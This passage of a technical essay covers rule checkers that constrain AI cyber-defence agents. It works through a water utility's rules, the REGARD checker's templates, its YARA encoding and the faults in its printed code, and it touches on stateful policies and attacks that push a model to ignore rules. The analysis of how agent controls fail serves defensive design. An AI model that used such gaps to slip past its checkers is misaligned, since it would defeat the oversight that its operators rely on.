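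The utility's experts could avoid most of this by not working in the notation. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, start with plain-language interviews and workshops. They then enter the results into fixed fields, including the source of the requirement, the event that triggers it and the condition to achieve. Recording the source is useful because somebody may want to know five years later whether a ban came from a regulator or from one engineer's bad experience.

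### The trouble with "unless"

"Isolate the server unless the bills are going out" sounds clear, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do while the bills are going out. Most listeners would assume that it must leave the server alone. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, argue that this is a natural assumption rather than part of the meaning. Their example is "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". One can add that she may attend remotely from Rome without contradicting the sentence, so it never ruled that out. They follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and define the terms like this:

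```
P unless Q                     =  if not Q then P
P unless Q, in which case R    =  (if not Q then P) and (if Q then R)
```

The second form is safer because the expert has to supply R. With only the first, if no other rule covers the server, the outcome depends on the checker's default. A default-deny checker will block the isolation while the bills are going out, and a checker that allows whatever no rule forbids will permit it.

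Stacking exceptions creates a worse problem. Suppose the utility's IT manager drafts this rule: "When a server is infected, isolate it, unless it is office hours, in which case ask the duty manager, unless the bills are going out, in which case leave it connected." The bills go out at two in the morning, outside office hours, so it is unclear whether the last exception applies.

| Office hours? | Bills going out? | Each exception modifies the one before it | The last exception that holds wins |
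|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Isolate | Isolate |
| Yes | No | Ask the duty manager | Ask the duty manager |
| Yes | Yes | Leave connected | Leave connected |
| No | Yes | **Isolate** | **Leave connected** |

Troquard and colleagues translate stacked exceptions as shown in the third column, so a later exception counts only if all the earlier ones hold. Calinescu and colleagues describe something closer to the fourth column, in which the agent follows the outermost exception if at least one exception holds. *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) gives both readings. In its prose, the last exception whose condition holds is the active one, but its formula also requires every earlier condition to hold. IT managers can certainly confuse the two readings if specialists in this notation do so within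 a page.

The difference could matter to a patient. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote a rule for a robot that supervises exercise in a rehabilitation centre. When the patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it offers encouragement, and if it has already done that, it asks how the patient is. The last exception is for physical problems caused by the exercise, when the robot suspends the session and alerts a nurse. Under the stricter reading, the robot shows the next exercise to a patient who is hurt but has finished every repetition. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order so that the robot wouldn't mistake a lack of motivation for an injury, and they leave severe problems to other parts of its software. But someone who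 read only the rule could easily think it protects every injured patient.

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, conclude that "unless" leads to logical inconsistencies, and replace it with a chain of "if", "else if" and "else". "Inconsistencies" seems too strong, since the definition from Troquard and colleagues works well once everyone adopts it. But "unless" is ambiguous, and the chain removes that ambiguity. It doesn't prevent other mistakes. Their version of the curtain rule begins "IF the user is dressed THEN open the curtains", which omits the user's request, presumably because they took it for granted, as an expert would.

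The simplest remedy for the utility is to show the expert a table like the one above, with a row for every combination of conditions, and ask for an answer in each row. The table doubles in length with each new condition, so it is practical for two or three exceptions but not for ten. When the IT manager saw the four rows, he realised that he would want to speak to somebody in every case, so the rule became "ask the duty manager" with no exceptions.

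### Agreeing on the words

Two experts can agree on the wording of a rule and mean different things by it. "Infected" is about as vague as "highly distressed" in the curtain rule. Assadi and Inverardi replace "highly distressed" with measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature. They also make "dressed" measurable by giving each garment a score and setting a threshold of 0.8. A user wearing one sock and a hat scores 0.23 and counts as undressed. The threshold gives a definite answer that people can dispute and correct.

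The utility's experts agree on these meanings:

| Word | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Workstation | One of the 400 office computers in the inventory |
| Control server | A server on the plant engineer's list of machines that run pumps, valves or chemical dosing |
| Infected | The detector's confidence is above a threshold that the analyst and the head of customer service have set |
| Isolate | Cut every network connection except the agent's own, so that the agent can still inspect and reconnect the machine |
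| Confirm | The duty manager approves this action on this machine, and silence doesn't count |
| Wipe | Erase the machine's disk, whether or not the agent reinstalls the software afterwards |

Each meaning refers to something that the agent can look up or measure, and each needs an owner who keeps it up to date.

A shared vocabulary also keeps experts from using two words for the same thing. If one rule bans "disconnecting" a server and another allows "isolating" it, a program won't detect the conflict unless someone has specified that the words mean the same thing. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a tool that uses a language model to suggest relations like this between the abilities named in the rules. The non-technical people who had written the rules then reviewed the suggestions, since they knew what they had meant.

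### Playbooks as a store of rules

Many organisations have already written down some of their experts' decisions in incident-response playbooks. The utility's malware playbook tells staff to isolate the workstation, copy its memory, wipe the disk and reinstall the software. If the machine is a server, they must phone the duty manager first. An interviewer can work backwards from these steps to the reasons for them. The phone call suggests that some action needs confirmation, and the order of the steps suggests that wiping destroys something worth keeping.

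A common format makes the search easier. The standards body OASIS publishes one called CACAO, short for Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations, and released version 2.0 in 2023. A CACAO playbook is a structured text file in which every step has a type and a pointer to the next step. An action step holds commands for a machine or instructions for a person, and a conditional step branches on a test. A step can also lead to different next steps depending on whether it succeeds or fails. The author can rate the playbook's impact on the organisation from 0 to 100. A company with its playbooks in this format could use a program to find every step that isolates a machine and list the checks before it.

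Playbooks are much less useful for finding bans. The utility's playbooks contain no rule against isolating a control server, because no script ever does so and nobody had to forbid it. Playbooks also seldom give reasons for their steps. The phone call may protect the billing run, or it may date from a time when only the duty manager had the password. So an expert should be asked why each playbook rule exists, and may well decide to drop the rule.

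### Five rules for the water utility

The questions that did most of the work at the utility were these:

| Wish | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Get infected machines off the network." | Which machines could the agent cut off at 3 a.m. without waking anybody? | Any office workstation. Its user can borrow a spare in the morning. |
| "Keep it away from the plant." | What happens in the first ten minutes if a control server loses its connection? | Operators can no longer see the pumps or the chlorine dosing. No infection would justify having the agent cause that. |
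| "Be careful with servers." | Would you isolate the billing server at noon? At 2 a.m.? | It depends each time, so the duty manager should decide. |
| "Don't shut down the office." | If the detector wrongly reported all 400 workstations, how many could you lose before somebody stepped in? | About 20. With fewer staff than that, reports of burst pipes would go unanswered. The duty manager needs about ten minutes to react. |
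| "Keep the evidence." | What would be gone for good after the clean-up? | Whatever was in the machine's memory, which may be the only trace of the malware. |

From the answers, the utility wrote five rules:

- R1: Isolate an infected workstation at once.
- R2: Never isolate the plant's control servers.
- R3: Isolate any other server only when the duty manager confirms.
- R4: Isolate no more than 5% of workstations (20) in any ten minutes.
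- R5: Copy a machine's memory before wiping it.

Anyone at the utility can read these rules, but they leave some issues unresolved. R1 both permits an action and requires it. A rule checker can enforce the permission, but it checks only planned actions, so it won't detect if the agent never plans to isolate an infected workstation. R5 sets a condition for wiping a machine but doesn't give anyone permission to wipe one. None of the five rules covers deleting a file or blocking an address, so under default deny the agent can't do either.

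R1 and R4 also conflict when ransomware reaches a twenty-first workstation within ten minutes, because R1 requires the agent to isolate the workstation at once and R4 forbids it. The analyst would make an exception for a real outbreak, but the agent can't reliably tell a real outbreak from a faulty detector, which is why the head of customer service asked for the limit. They agree that R4 takes precedence and that the agent must alert the duty manager when it reaches the limit. If nobody responds, a faulty detector could still take all 400 workstations offline in a little over three hours.

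## Turning a rule into a template and then into code

The water utility's five rules are clear to the people who wrote them, but they differ in form. R2 names a group of machines, R4 sets a percentage, and R5 depends on what the agent did a moment earlier. Writing every rule in the same *template*, a fixed form with named fields to fill in, makes the rules uniform enough for a program to compare them with a planned action.

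For defence agents, this approach appears to start with REGARD, the rule checker that sits between planning and execution. Panigrahi and colleagues built it at Mississippi State University and the US government's Argonne National Laboratory.

### What the checker receives and returns

REGARD consists of a back-end database of rules and a front-end web program, and the rest of the agent can reach the rules only through the front end. For each action in a plan, the planner sends the front end a short message containing the action, its source and its target. The front end searches the rules for a match and selects a final action, which may be the planned action, a modified version or a refusal. It then sends the result and a copy of the original message to the component that carries out actions.

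The planner doesn't wait for a reply. Panigrahi and colleagues chose this "fire-and-forget" arrangement so that the system could handle more requests, but it has a drawback they don't discuss. Suppose a plan is to isolate a server and then restore it from backup. REGARD checks each action separately, so it could block the first and allow the second. The agent would then restore a machine that the intruder can still reach, and the planner would get no warning unless the monitoring step detected the problem.

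Experts can edit rules on a web page. A programming interface handles bulk changes and version control, which gives auditors a history of who changed what. Neither the planner nor the executing component has access to these management interfaces or to the database. An intruder who takes over the planner can therefore propose harmful actions but can't change the rules that forbid them.

### Three layers

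The top layer is the *meta-template*, which defines the fields that every rule must have, whatever the system. The middle layer is a template for one managed system, which sets the allowed values for some of those fields. The bottom layer is the individual rule, which fills in the fields.

The action field shows how the layers fit together. In the meta-template, an action is one of four general operations. The website template replaces them with HTTP methods, the words at the start of a web request that specify what the server should do:

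| Operation in the meta-template | Value in the website template |
|---|---|
| Create | POST |
| Read | GET |
| Update | PUT |
| Delete | DELETE |

The website template also defines a standard refusal, the 404 "not found" error. Network equipment needs different values, so Panigrahi and colleagues take its actions from TCP, the protocol computers use to open and close connections. One action is SYN, the message a computer sends to open a connection, and the standard refusal is CLOSED.

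The website fits the four operations well because web requests follow much the same scheme. The network fits less well, because adding a firewall rule creates something but opening a connection does so only loosely. The utility would have a similar problem with "isolate", which might count as updating a network switch or deleting a connection. Adding "isolate" to the utility's own template, with the meaning its experts have already agreed on, would be simpler.

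Software can use a template to reject a rule that couldn't work, such as a website rule with the action "ISOLATE", but it can't check whether an acceptable value is the right one. If the expert wanted to ban deletion and somebody entered GET, the rule would pass the check and ban reading instead. In REGARD, the domain expert also writes the system template, so a mistake there, such as leaving out an action, affects every rule for that system.

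### The seven fields

R2, the ban on isolating the plant's control servers, would fill in the form like this:

| Field | What it holds | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique name, made of a category and subcategories | PLANT-CONTROL-1 |
| Source | Where the action comes from, such as a username or network address | any |
| Action | The operation | isolate |
| Scope | The resources that the rule covers | control servers |
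| Constraint | Whether to allow the action, deny it, or allow it and log it | deny |
| Final action | What the checker passes on in place of the planned action | leave connected |
| Handler | Optional program code for whatever the other fields can't express | none |

The first four fields form the "if" part of the rule and the last three form the "then" part:

```
if    {identifier, source, action, scope}
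then  {constraint, final action, handler}
```

The "if" part of the rule doesn't use the identifier, because a planned action arrives without one to compare. The identifier is a label for people, so it should describe the rule. Panigrahi and colleagues base their labels on types of attack, such as WEB-FE-SQL for SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web form. They label their ban on deleting web pages WEB-FE-XSS-1, but XSS normally stands for cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a page and has no particular connection with deletion. An administrator searching the database for rules about deletion could easily miss the ban.

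A more serious limitation is that none of the values that Panigrahi and colleagues list for the constraint field ("allow", "deny" and "allowWithLog") covers actions that a person must confirm. The value "allowWithLog" lets the action through and records it for an administrator to look at later. None of these values can therefore express R3, which requires the duty manager to confirm before the agent isolates a server.

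They offer the three values as examples. An organisation could add a fourth, "confirm", because REGARD's web page can ask an administrator for input.

R1 fits only in part. "Isolate" and "workstation" go into the action and scope fields, but no field covers "infected", which depends on the detector's confidence. The handler can run any code, so it could look up that confidence. R4 and R5 would also need the handler, because they depend on what the agent has already done. So of the utility's five rules, only R2 fits the form as it stands. Panigrahi and colleagues provide a place for the handler but no worked example of one. The template helps less as more rules depend on the handler, because the plant engineer can read a form with seven fields but probably can't read a Python function.

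### From a sentence to a decision

In plain English, one of the published rules is "Nobody may delete anything from the website, whatever address the request comes from."

The next step is to turn the sentence into a *tuple*, an ordered list of values. This rule has no handler, so the tuple has six:

```
(WEB-FE-XSS-1, any, DELETE, /, deny, return 404)
```

The slash is the top of the website's directory tree, so the scope includes every page below it.

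REGARD then needs the rule in a language that a program can run. Panigrahi and colleagues chose YARA, which malware researchers use to describe families of malicious programs, mainly because many security teams already know it. An ordinary YARA rule lists pieces of text or code to search for in a file and a condition that specifies which of them must be present. REGARD uses the same search on the short message that describes a planned action. The tuple could also be translated for another rule engine.

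The source, action and scope become the text to search for. The constraint and final action go into a section called "meta", which YARA normally uses for notes such as the author's name. A handler would become a callback, a function that runs when YARA finds a match. With the date and author left out, and with underscores in the name, the rule looks like this:

```
rule WEB_FE_XSS_1 {
  meta:
    constraint = "deny"
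    alt_action = "return 404"
  strings:
    $source     = "*"
    $int_action = "DELETE"
    $scope      = "/"
  condition:
    $source and $int_action and $scope
}
```

Now the planner sends a message with the action DELETE, the source 1.2.3.4 and the target /products. The rule matches because its action is also DELETE, its asterisk stands for any source, and /products lies below the top of the site. REGARD reads "deny" and "return 404" from the meta section, discards the deletion and passes on the 404 error. This is the intended behaviour, but the printed code departs from it in places.

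YARA only reports which rules match and does not interpret "deny". A separate Python program reads the notes and acts on them, so an organisation that reviews only the YARA rules has not reviewed the whole checker.

The rule's meaning can also change between the sentence and the code. Many websites delete things through POST requests, for example when somebody presses a "remove product" button on a form. A rule that looks for the word DELETE won't match such a request, though the expert meant to include it. This would be a translation error even if every field had a permitted value. To avoid it, whoever writes the website's template has to know how that site deletes things.

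It is also unclear whether the rule covers the agent's own actions or requests from others. In the published example, the planner is about to let the computer at 1.2.3.4 delete the products page, and the 404 error is the reply to whoever made that request. This is the kind of decision a web firewall makes. Elsewhere, Panigrahi and colleagues describe limits on the agent's own actions, such as deleting a Windows registry key or changing the file that tells a computer where to find websites. The seven fields can hold either kind of rule, but "404" is an odd reply to an agent that tried to delete a file. Before writing any rules, an organisation should decide whether "source" means the agent, the person using it or the outside computer that made the request.

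### Default deny and the expert's workload

REGARD uses default deny, which Panigrahi and colleagues consider more secure than allowing whatever no rule forbids. They acknowledge that default deny gives the expert extra work, because somebody has to create and maintain rules for every action the agent might need.

Multiplying the kinds of action by the groups of machines gives a rough estimate of the work. If the utility's agent can take 12 kinds of action and the utility has sorted its machines into 6 groups, there are 72 combinations, and the agent can't use any of them until an expert writes a rule that permits it. Broad scopes help a lot, since one rule that allows the agent to copy the memory of any machine covers six combinations. But a software update that gives the agent a thirteenth action adds six more combinations to consider.

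Under default deny, the agent couldn't isolate a control server even if the utility deleted the ban, R2, because no other rule permits it. The ban becomes useful when somebody later writes a permission that is too broad, such as "isolate any infected machine in the main building", and the control servers are in that building. R2 would still protect them because of the way REGARD settles conflicts.

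### When two rules match

If a planned action matches several rules, the most restrictive one wins. Panigrahi and colleagues illustrate this with two rules for a file system:

| Rule | Action | Scope | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | delete | /users | deny |
| 2 | delete | /users/admin | allow |

The agent plans to delete /users/admin. This folder is inside /users, so both rules match. Denying is more restrictive than allowing, so REGARD returns "Permission denied".

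The second rule can never have any effect, because every action that matches it also matches the first, which always wins. Its obvious purpose is to make an exception to the first rule, but no "allow" rule can make an exception to the ban on /users, no matter where the rule is placed or how specific it is.

Exceptions in the other direction work. If the first rule allowed deletion in /users and the second denied it in /users/admin, the agent could delete everything in /users except the admin folder. An expert can therefore say "you may, except here" but not "you must never, except here". People use both, and the second is common in safety rules. For example, the plant engineer might want to exempt a spare control server from R2 because it isn't connected to any pumps. If he adds a rule that allows the agent to isolate the spare, the database will accept the rule but the checker will ignore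 it.

Each way around this has a drawback. He could delete the ban, permit only the spare and rely on default deny for the rest, but then nothing would protect the other control servers if someone later wrote an overly broad permission. He could replace the ban with separate bans for each of the other control servers, but then somebody has to remember to add one for every new server. Or a programmer could write the exception into a handler, where the engineer can't check it.

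The conflict rule is still a sensible choice for a defence agent, because nobody can weaken a ban by accident and a plant manager can add bans to head office's rules without studying how they interact. The main alternative, letting the more specific rule win, would make the exception for the spare server work, but it would also let a careless permission for a working control server override R2.

REGARD doesn't warn the engineer about permissions that can never take effect. For simple scopes like these, a program could detect them by comparing each new permission with the existing bans. The engineer would then learn of the problem when he entered the rule, rather than during an attack.

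The rule about restrictiveness also doesn't settle some cases. Each managed system sets its own order of precedence, but two rules may refuse the same request with different final actions. If one returns an error and the other sends the request to a quarantine area, it isn't obvious which is more restrictive. Panigrahi and colleagues list more robust conflict resolution as future work.

### Two systems, four rules, four inputs

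Panigrahi and colleagues try out the design on a website and a network management system, with two rules for each. They give REGARD one input per rule, always from the address 1.2.3.4:

| System | Rule | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Nobody may delete anything | DELETE /products | 404 |
| Website | Nobody may read anything under /admin | GET /admin/user | 404 |
| Network | Nobody may connect to the name server | SYN to 10.10.10.20 | CLOSED |
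| Network | Nobody may add firewall rules | ADD at 10.10.10.10 | CLOSED |

They work through these cases on paper but demonstrate only the third in code, using a single Python file that holds the rules and the matching logic.

All four rules are bans, and all four inputs break them. But REGARD denies by default, so it should have refused these inputs even with an empty database, and the results can't show that the rules had any effect. None of the four cases involves a permission, a log entry, a request for confirmation, a handler or two conflicting rules. A more informative test would include a permission, an input that REGARD should allow and a similar one it should refuse.

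The paper also has no study of experts. Nobody outside the project tried to write a rule in the template, so there is no evidence of how long it takes, which fields confuse people or how often a finished rule means something other than what its writer intended. The paper doesn't give an error rate for the checker's decisions either. It is best read as a design with worked examples, which is specific enough for somebody else to build and test, unlike most proposals for controlling defence agents.

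### Later versions

In undated slides, the same research group (Panigrahi and colleagues) calls the original system REGARD 1.0 and contrasts its strict matching with a version 2.0 based on a graph neural network. This is a program that learns from examples of connected things, here computers and the traffic between them. The group promises evaluation results "very soon" and leaves explaining the program's decisions and testing it on a working system for future work.

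In *IRSKG*, Panigrahi, Mitra and colleagues (2024) describe how the rules would reach such a network. They keep the meta-template and the system templates but store each rule as a link in a graph, which records who may do what to which resource. A ban is a link with the property "deny". The graph also contains the system's logs, and the network's training data includes a count of each machine's connections. For a rule that bars every machine from changing the router at 10.10.10.10, they replace the router's count with −1,000,000. This number is meant to be so far below the others that the network learns to ignore any link to the router.

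This means a ban strongly discourages a response but does not rule it out. An expert can predict what a strict-matching checker will do by reading the rule, but can only find out what a trained model will do by testing it. Panigrahi and colleagues also point out that the number has to be large compared with the other counts in the graph, so a value that works today may be too small for a busier network. Their architecture keeps a separate component that checks the chosen response against the rules before anything happens. That component is essential because they report no figures for how often the model gets a decision right.

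The newest version adds a language model. *IRSDA* (Panigrahi, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies this version to Online Boutique, a Google demonstration shop made up of eleven small services. In the paper's hypothetical attack, an intruder has taken over the shop's front end and is using the shop's email service to send spam. An administrator's rule denies connections from the front end to the email service. When a security analyst asks whether there is an active breach, the system answers that the front end is compromised and is attempting a connection that the administrator has prohibited. When the analyst then asks about the rule, the system returns the stored version.

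Letting an administrator ask which rule blocked an action is more useful than showing only "CLOSED", especially if the administrator didn't help write the rule. The evidence that the model can apply rules is weak. Panigrahi and colleagues write that it can "reliably generate decisions" from the stored policies, but they support this with one invented incident and one ban, and report no error rate. They also leave out attacks on the AI components, although an intruder would have good reason to try to get the model to ignore a rule.

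No other group seems to have published a test or deployment of any of these versions. For an organisation that wants to build on them now, the original matching is the better basis for decisions because its results are predictable. The language model could then explain those decisions without being able to change them.

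## Where REGARD's published code departs from its stated rules

Panigrahi and colleagues present each of REGARD's two network rules as an English sentence, a tuple, a YARA rule and part of a Python program. Readers can therefore look for translation errors by comparing the versions, which differ in meaning in five ways.

All five differences are in the paper's printed listings, and the code in the group's public repository for its agent may differ. The listings are fragments of a demonstration that Panigrahi and colleagues deliberately kept simple, and one variable in them is never defined. The faults are therefore useful examples of what can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

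### One action, step by step

One rule bans connections to the name server at 10.10.10.20, and the other bans new firewall rules at 10.10.10.10. In the demonstration, a computer at 1.2.3.4 tries to connect to the name server. The program handles the attempt in three steps.

1. *Prepare the message.* The program renames the fields and replaces the address 1.2.3.4 with an asterisk:

```
{"int_action": "SYN", "source": "*", "scope": "10.10.10.20"}
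```

2. *Search it.* YARA looks for each rule's three pieces of text. The name-server rule needs "*", "SYN" and "10.10.10.20", which are all there. The firewall rule needs "ADD", which isn't.

3. *Build the output.* In plain words, the code does this:

```
if any rule matched:
    for each matching rule:
        read its constraint and its final action
        if the constraint is "deny", add the final action to a list
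    send the list
otherwise:
    send "CLOSED"
```

The name-server rule's final action is "return CLOSED", so the program should send those two words. But the output in the paper is just "CLOSED", which is what the program sends when no rule has matched. The group's slides show "return CLOSED" for the same input. Somebody may have tidied the output for the paper, or the paper may show a run in which the rule didn't match.

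The last step also depends on which Python library is installed. The code looks up its matches under the key "main", which suits the library described in *yara.rules*, because that library returns matches in a dictionary. The official library returns a list, according to YARA's guide for Python users, so the lookup would crash whenever a rule matched. The traces below assume the dictionary.

### No value for "ask a person"

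The constraint field has no listed value for actions that a person must confirm, although Panigrahi and colleagues kept that class of action in their 2024 paper on IRSKG.

Suppose an expert wants a person to confirm every new firewall rule at 10.10.10.10. The agent plans to add one. What happens depends on how the writer gets round the missing value:

| What the writer enters | Result by the paper's definitions | Result in the printed program |
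|---|---|---|
| deny | Refused | Refused |
| allow | Goes ahead | Empty list |
| allowWithLog | Goes ahead, and an administrator can read about it later | Empty list, no log entry |
| confirm | Undefined | Empty list |
| No rule at all | Refused | Refused |

Nobody is asked in any of these cases. A cautious rule writer will choose "deny" or leave the rule out, and the agent will then refuse an action that the duty manager might have approved in seconds. This refusal is wrong, but it looks like default deny working as intended, so it could go unnoticed until somebody needs the action.

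A handler could contact a person, but adding one to the demonstration would make the printed program refuse every action. REGARD's handlers are YARA callbacks. In the library that returns a dictionary, a search given a callback returns an empty one, because the callback is supposed to keep its own record of the matches. The program would treat the empty dictionary as a sign that no rule had matched.

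By default, the official library runs the callback for every rule, whether or not the rule matched. A handler that doesn't check for a match would therefore phone the duty manager about rules unrelated to the planned action.

### The wrong address in the firewall rule

The firewall rule covers 10.10.10.10 in the tuple and the first YARA version, but 10.10.10.20, the name server's address, in the program. The program's version is also missing the constraint and final action, which the program needs to build the output.

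In the paper's example for this rule, which the demonstration doesn't run, 1.2.3.4 tries to add a firewall rule at 10.10.10.10. In the printed program, the message would contain the asterisk and "ADD" but not "10.10.10.20", so neither rule would match and the program would send "CLOSED". That is the right decision, but it would come from default deny, not from the rule the example illustrates.

If the agent instead plans the same action at 10.10.10.20, the faulty rule does match. The program then tries to read a constraint that isn't there and stops with an error. The component that carries out actions receives nothing, so the firewall doesn't change. But the planner doesn't wait for replies and wouldn't detect the failure. Default deny doesn't apply, because a rule matched.

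A copying mistake would explain both defects. The paper prints each YARA rule in two parts, with the constraint and final action in the second. Somebody who copied the first part of the name-server rule and changed the name and action, but forgot to change the address, would have produced the faulty rule.

YARA's compiler could not have caught the wrong address, because the address is valid syntax. According to YARA's manual, the "meta" section only stores extra information and can't affect whether a rule matches, so a rule with no constraint also compiles. The compiler could have caught two errors in the earlier version of the firewall rule, which contains "and and" and has hyphens in its name, where YARA allows only letters, digits and underscores. The program's version corrects both.

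### An asterisk that only means an asterisk

The tuples give the source as "any", but the YARA rules give it as an asterisk in quotation marks. YARA looks for quoted text exactly as written, so it doesn't treat the asterisk as a wildcard, as a file search for "*.pdf" would. Each rule therefore matches only if the message contains an actual asterisk.

No network address does. The demonstration works because the program replaces 1.2.3.4, the one address in the test, with an asterisk before the search.

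If a computer at 5.6.7.8 tries to connect to the name server, its address stays in the message. YARA finds "SYN" and "10.10.10.20" but no asterisk, so the rule meant for every computer doesn't match. The program still sends "CLOSED" because it denies connections by default, which hides the fault.

The replacement also means that a rule banning 1.2.3.4 by name could never match, because the program removes that address before YARA scans the text. The program replaces the address wherever it occurs, even inside a longer one, so 11.2.3.4 becomes "1*", which satisfies the rule by accident because it contains an asterisk.

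Panigrahi and colleagues say their matching uses regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. YARA supports these only between slashes, but the listings use quotation marks. Even in a regular expression, an asterisk on its own wouldn't mean "any source", because it means "repeat the previous item any number of times". The simplest correction is to delete the source from the rule and its condition, since a rule that doesn't mention the source applies to every source. The line that replaces 1.2.3.4 can then be deleted too.

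### One address inside another

YARA searches the whole message for each piece of text in a rule, so a search for "10.10.10.20" also matches "10.10.10.200". If 1.2.3.4 tries to connect to 10.10.10.200, YARA finds all three pieces of text in the name-server rule, and the program sends "return CLOSED".

This does no harm with only the two published rules, because default deny would have refused the connection anyway. But once an expert adds a rule that allows connections to 10.10.10.200, both rules match and the ban takes precedence, so the connection is wrongly refused.

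The text "10.10.10.20" appears in 33 addresses. The first number can be 10, 110 or 210, and the last can be 20 or anything from 200 to 209. Ten of the 32 unintended addresses are on the same local network as the name server, where an organisation could easily have other machines.

The same fault in a permission would be more dangerous. Suppose the water utility allowed its agent to isolate a spare server at 10.10.10.20, and a control server had the address 10.10.10.200. The permission would cover both servers. Default deny wouldn't stop the agent from isolating the control server, because a rule had matched, so only the ban on isolating control servers could prevent it.

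YARA can easily prevent matches on partial addresses with the word "fullword". Placed after a piece of text, it makes that text match only when no letter or digit comes directly before or after it, which excludes all 32 unintended addresses.

YARA doesn't check which field an address appears in. The program renames the message's fields to match the names in the rules, but this has no effect on the search, because "$scope" in a YARA rule is just a label for a piece of text that YARA will accept anywhere in the message. If somebody corrected the asterisk by removing the source from the rule, the rule against connecting *to* the name server at 10.10.10.20 would also match connections *from* it, since the server's address appears as the source when it opens a connection. Searching for the field name and the address together would solve this, as long as every message has the same spacing and punctuation.

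Plain-text matching can also miss addresses that a rule covers. The network template allows a range of addresses as the scope, such as 10.10.10.0/24, which covers all 256 addresses beginning with 10.10.10. YARA would look for the characters "10.10.10.0/24", which don't occur in a message about 10.10.10.20. A ban on the range would therefore protect none of those addresses, and default deny would again hide the problem.

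### Permissions that produce nothing

The printed program has no code for "allow" or "allowWithLog". It adds something to its list only when the constraint is "deny".

Suppose an expert writes a rule that allows anybody to connect to a web server at 10.10.10.30. When 1.2.3.4 tries to connect, the rule matches, and the program reads "allow", adds nothing, and sends an empty list. If the expert left out the final action, which seems reasonable for a permission, the program stops with an error instead, because it tries to read the action before the constraint.

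Panigrahi and colleagues don't specify how the executing component should treat an empty list. Most obviously, it means there is nothing to do, which makes this a wrong refusal. But the program also sends a copy of the original message, which includes the planned action, so another programmer might take an empty list to mean "no objections" and carry out that action. That would be right for "allow" but wrong for an improvised "confirm", which produces the same empty list.

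A rule did match, so default deny did not cause this refusal. As printed, the program can't permit an action because of any rule marked "allow". An organisation that installed it would discover this on the first day, so in practice this is probably the least dangerous of the five faults.

The output code also lacks the promised conflict resolution. A ban overrides a permission only because the permission adds nothing to the list. If two bans match, the program sends both final actions and leaves the executing component to resolve any conflict between them.

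### Five kinds of error and how to catch them

| Fault | Kind of error | Effect in the printed program | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No value for "ask a person" | Lost category | Wrong refusal | Fill in the form for one rule of each class before writing any code |
| Wrong address and missing entries in the firewall rule | Copying slip | Hidden at 10.10.10.10, crash at 10.10.10.20 | Run the paper's own firewall example and see which rule matches |
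| Asterisk for "any source" | Changed meaning of a symbol | Hidden | Repeat the name-server test from a second address |
| 10.10.10.20 found in 10.10.10.200 | Over-broad match | Hidden until somebody adds a permission, then wrong refusal | Try an address that differs by one digit at the end |
| No code for "allow" | Missing branch | Wrong refusal, or a crash if the rule has no final action | Write one permission and try an action it should let through |

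The missing branch is a translation error only in a broad sense, because the rule correctly contains the word "allow". But that word has no meaning in YARA until the Python program interprets it, so the program is part of the translation and needs the same scrutiny as the rules.

In the tests for the copying slip, the asterisk and the over-broad match, as in the paper's own four examples, the program refuses the action whether the rule is right or wrong. Each test therefore has to show which rule matched, and YARA supplies the rule's name with every match. Alternatively, the tester could run the tests on a copy of the program that allows any action no rule forbids. The faulty firewall rule would then fail to stop the agent from changing the firewall, which would be easy to notice.

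The order of repairs also matters, because the broken bans do little damage while no permission works. Somebody would probably fix the missing code for "allow" first, since it is the most conspicuous fault. Suppose a programmer does so, and an expert then permits the agent to add firewall rules anywhere on the 10.10.10 network, trusting the ban to protect 10.10.10.10. The permission matches, but the ban doesn't because it has the wrong address. The agent changes the firewall, and the log shows that a rule allowed it.

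## Rules about amounts, timing and order

REGARD couldn't enforce the water utility's rule R4 even if every fault in REGARD's printed code were fixed. R4 lets the agent isolate at most 20 workstations in any ten minutes, so whether it allows another isolation depends on what the agent has done recently. REGARD's template describes only one planned action.

### Which rules need a memory

| Rule | What the checker has to know | Can it judge the action alone? |
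|---|---|---|
| R1: isolate an infected workstation | The machine's group and the detector's confidence | Yes, if the template has a field for confidence |
| R2: never isolate a control server | The machine's group | Yes |
| R3: isolate other servers only when the duty manager confirms | The machine's group and the duty manager's answer | Yes, if the answer travels with the action |
| R4: isolate at most 20 workstations in any ten minutes | How many the agent has isolated in the past ten minutes | No |
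| R5: copy a machine's memory before wiping it | Whether the agent has already copied it | No |

A checker that keeps no record of earlier requests can't enforce a limit of 20 isolated workstations. If ransomware reaches 21 workstations and the planner requests isolation for each, the requests differ only in the machine's address. The checker can allow or refuse them all, but it can't allow 20 and refuse the last. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) makes the same distinction for payments. Checking a cap on a single transfer requires only the request, whereas checking a team's daily budget also requires a record of what the team has spent.

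The order of events matters in attacks too. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) describes an intruder who reads a private key on a Linux machine, connects to another machine on port 22 and runs a command there. Each step is normal by itself. Linux filters that keep no record of earlier events can block every connection to port 22 or none, so they can't block only the connection that follows the theft of a key.

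Tests on agents that make payments or do office work also support giving checkers a memory of earlier steps. In *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a checker without memory approved all 500 requests in a series of transfers that were each valid alone. A checker with the same scoring plus memory let the agent carry out only two by itself, though the test doesn't show that two was the right number. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked out which attacks their rules would still permit if an attacker completely controlled the agent. On a benchmark of long tasks, rules that considered earlier steps would block 62–85% of attacks, about twice as many as simple lists of permitted tools.

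### Policy languages: who may do what to which machine

Policy languages come from access control, and R2 is the kind of rule they handle best. In Cedar, a language from Amazon, it would be:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"isolate",
  resource in Group::"control-servers"
);
```

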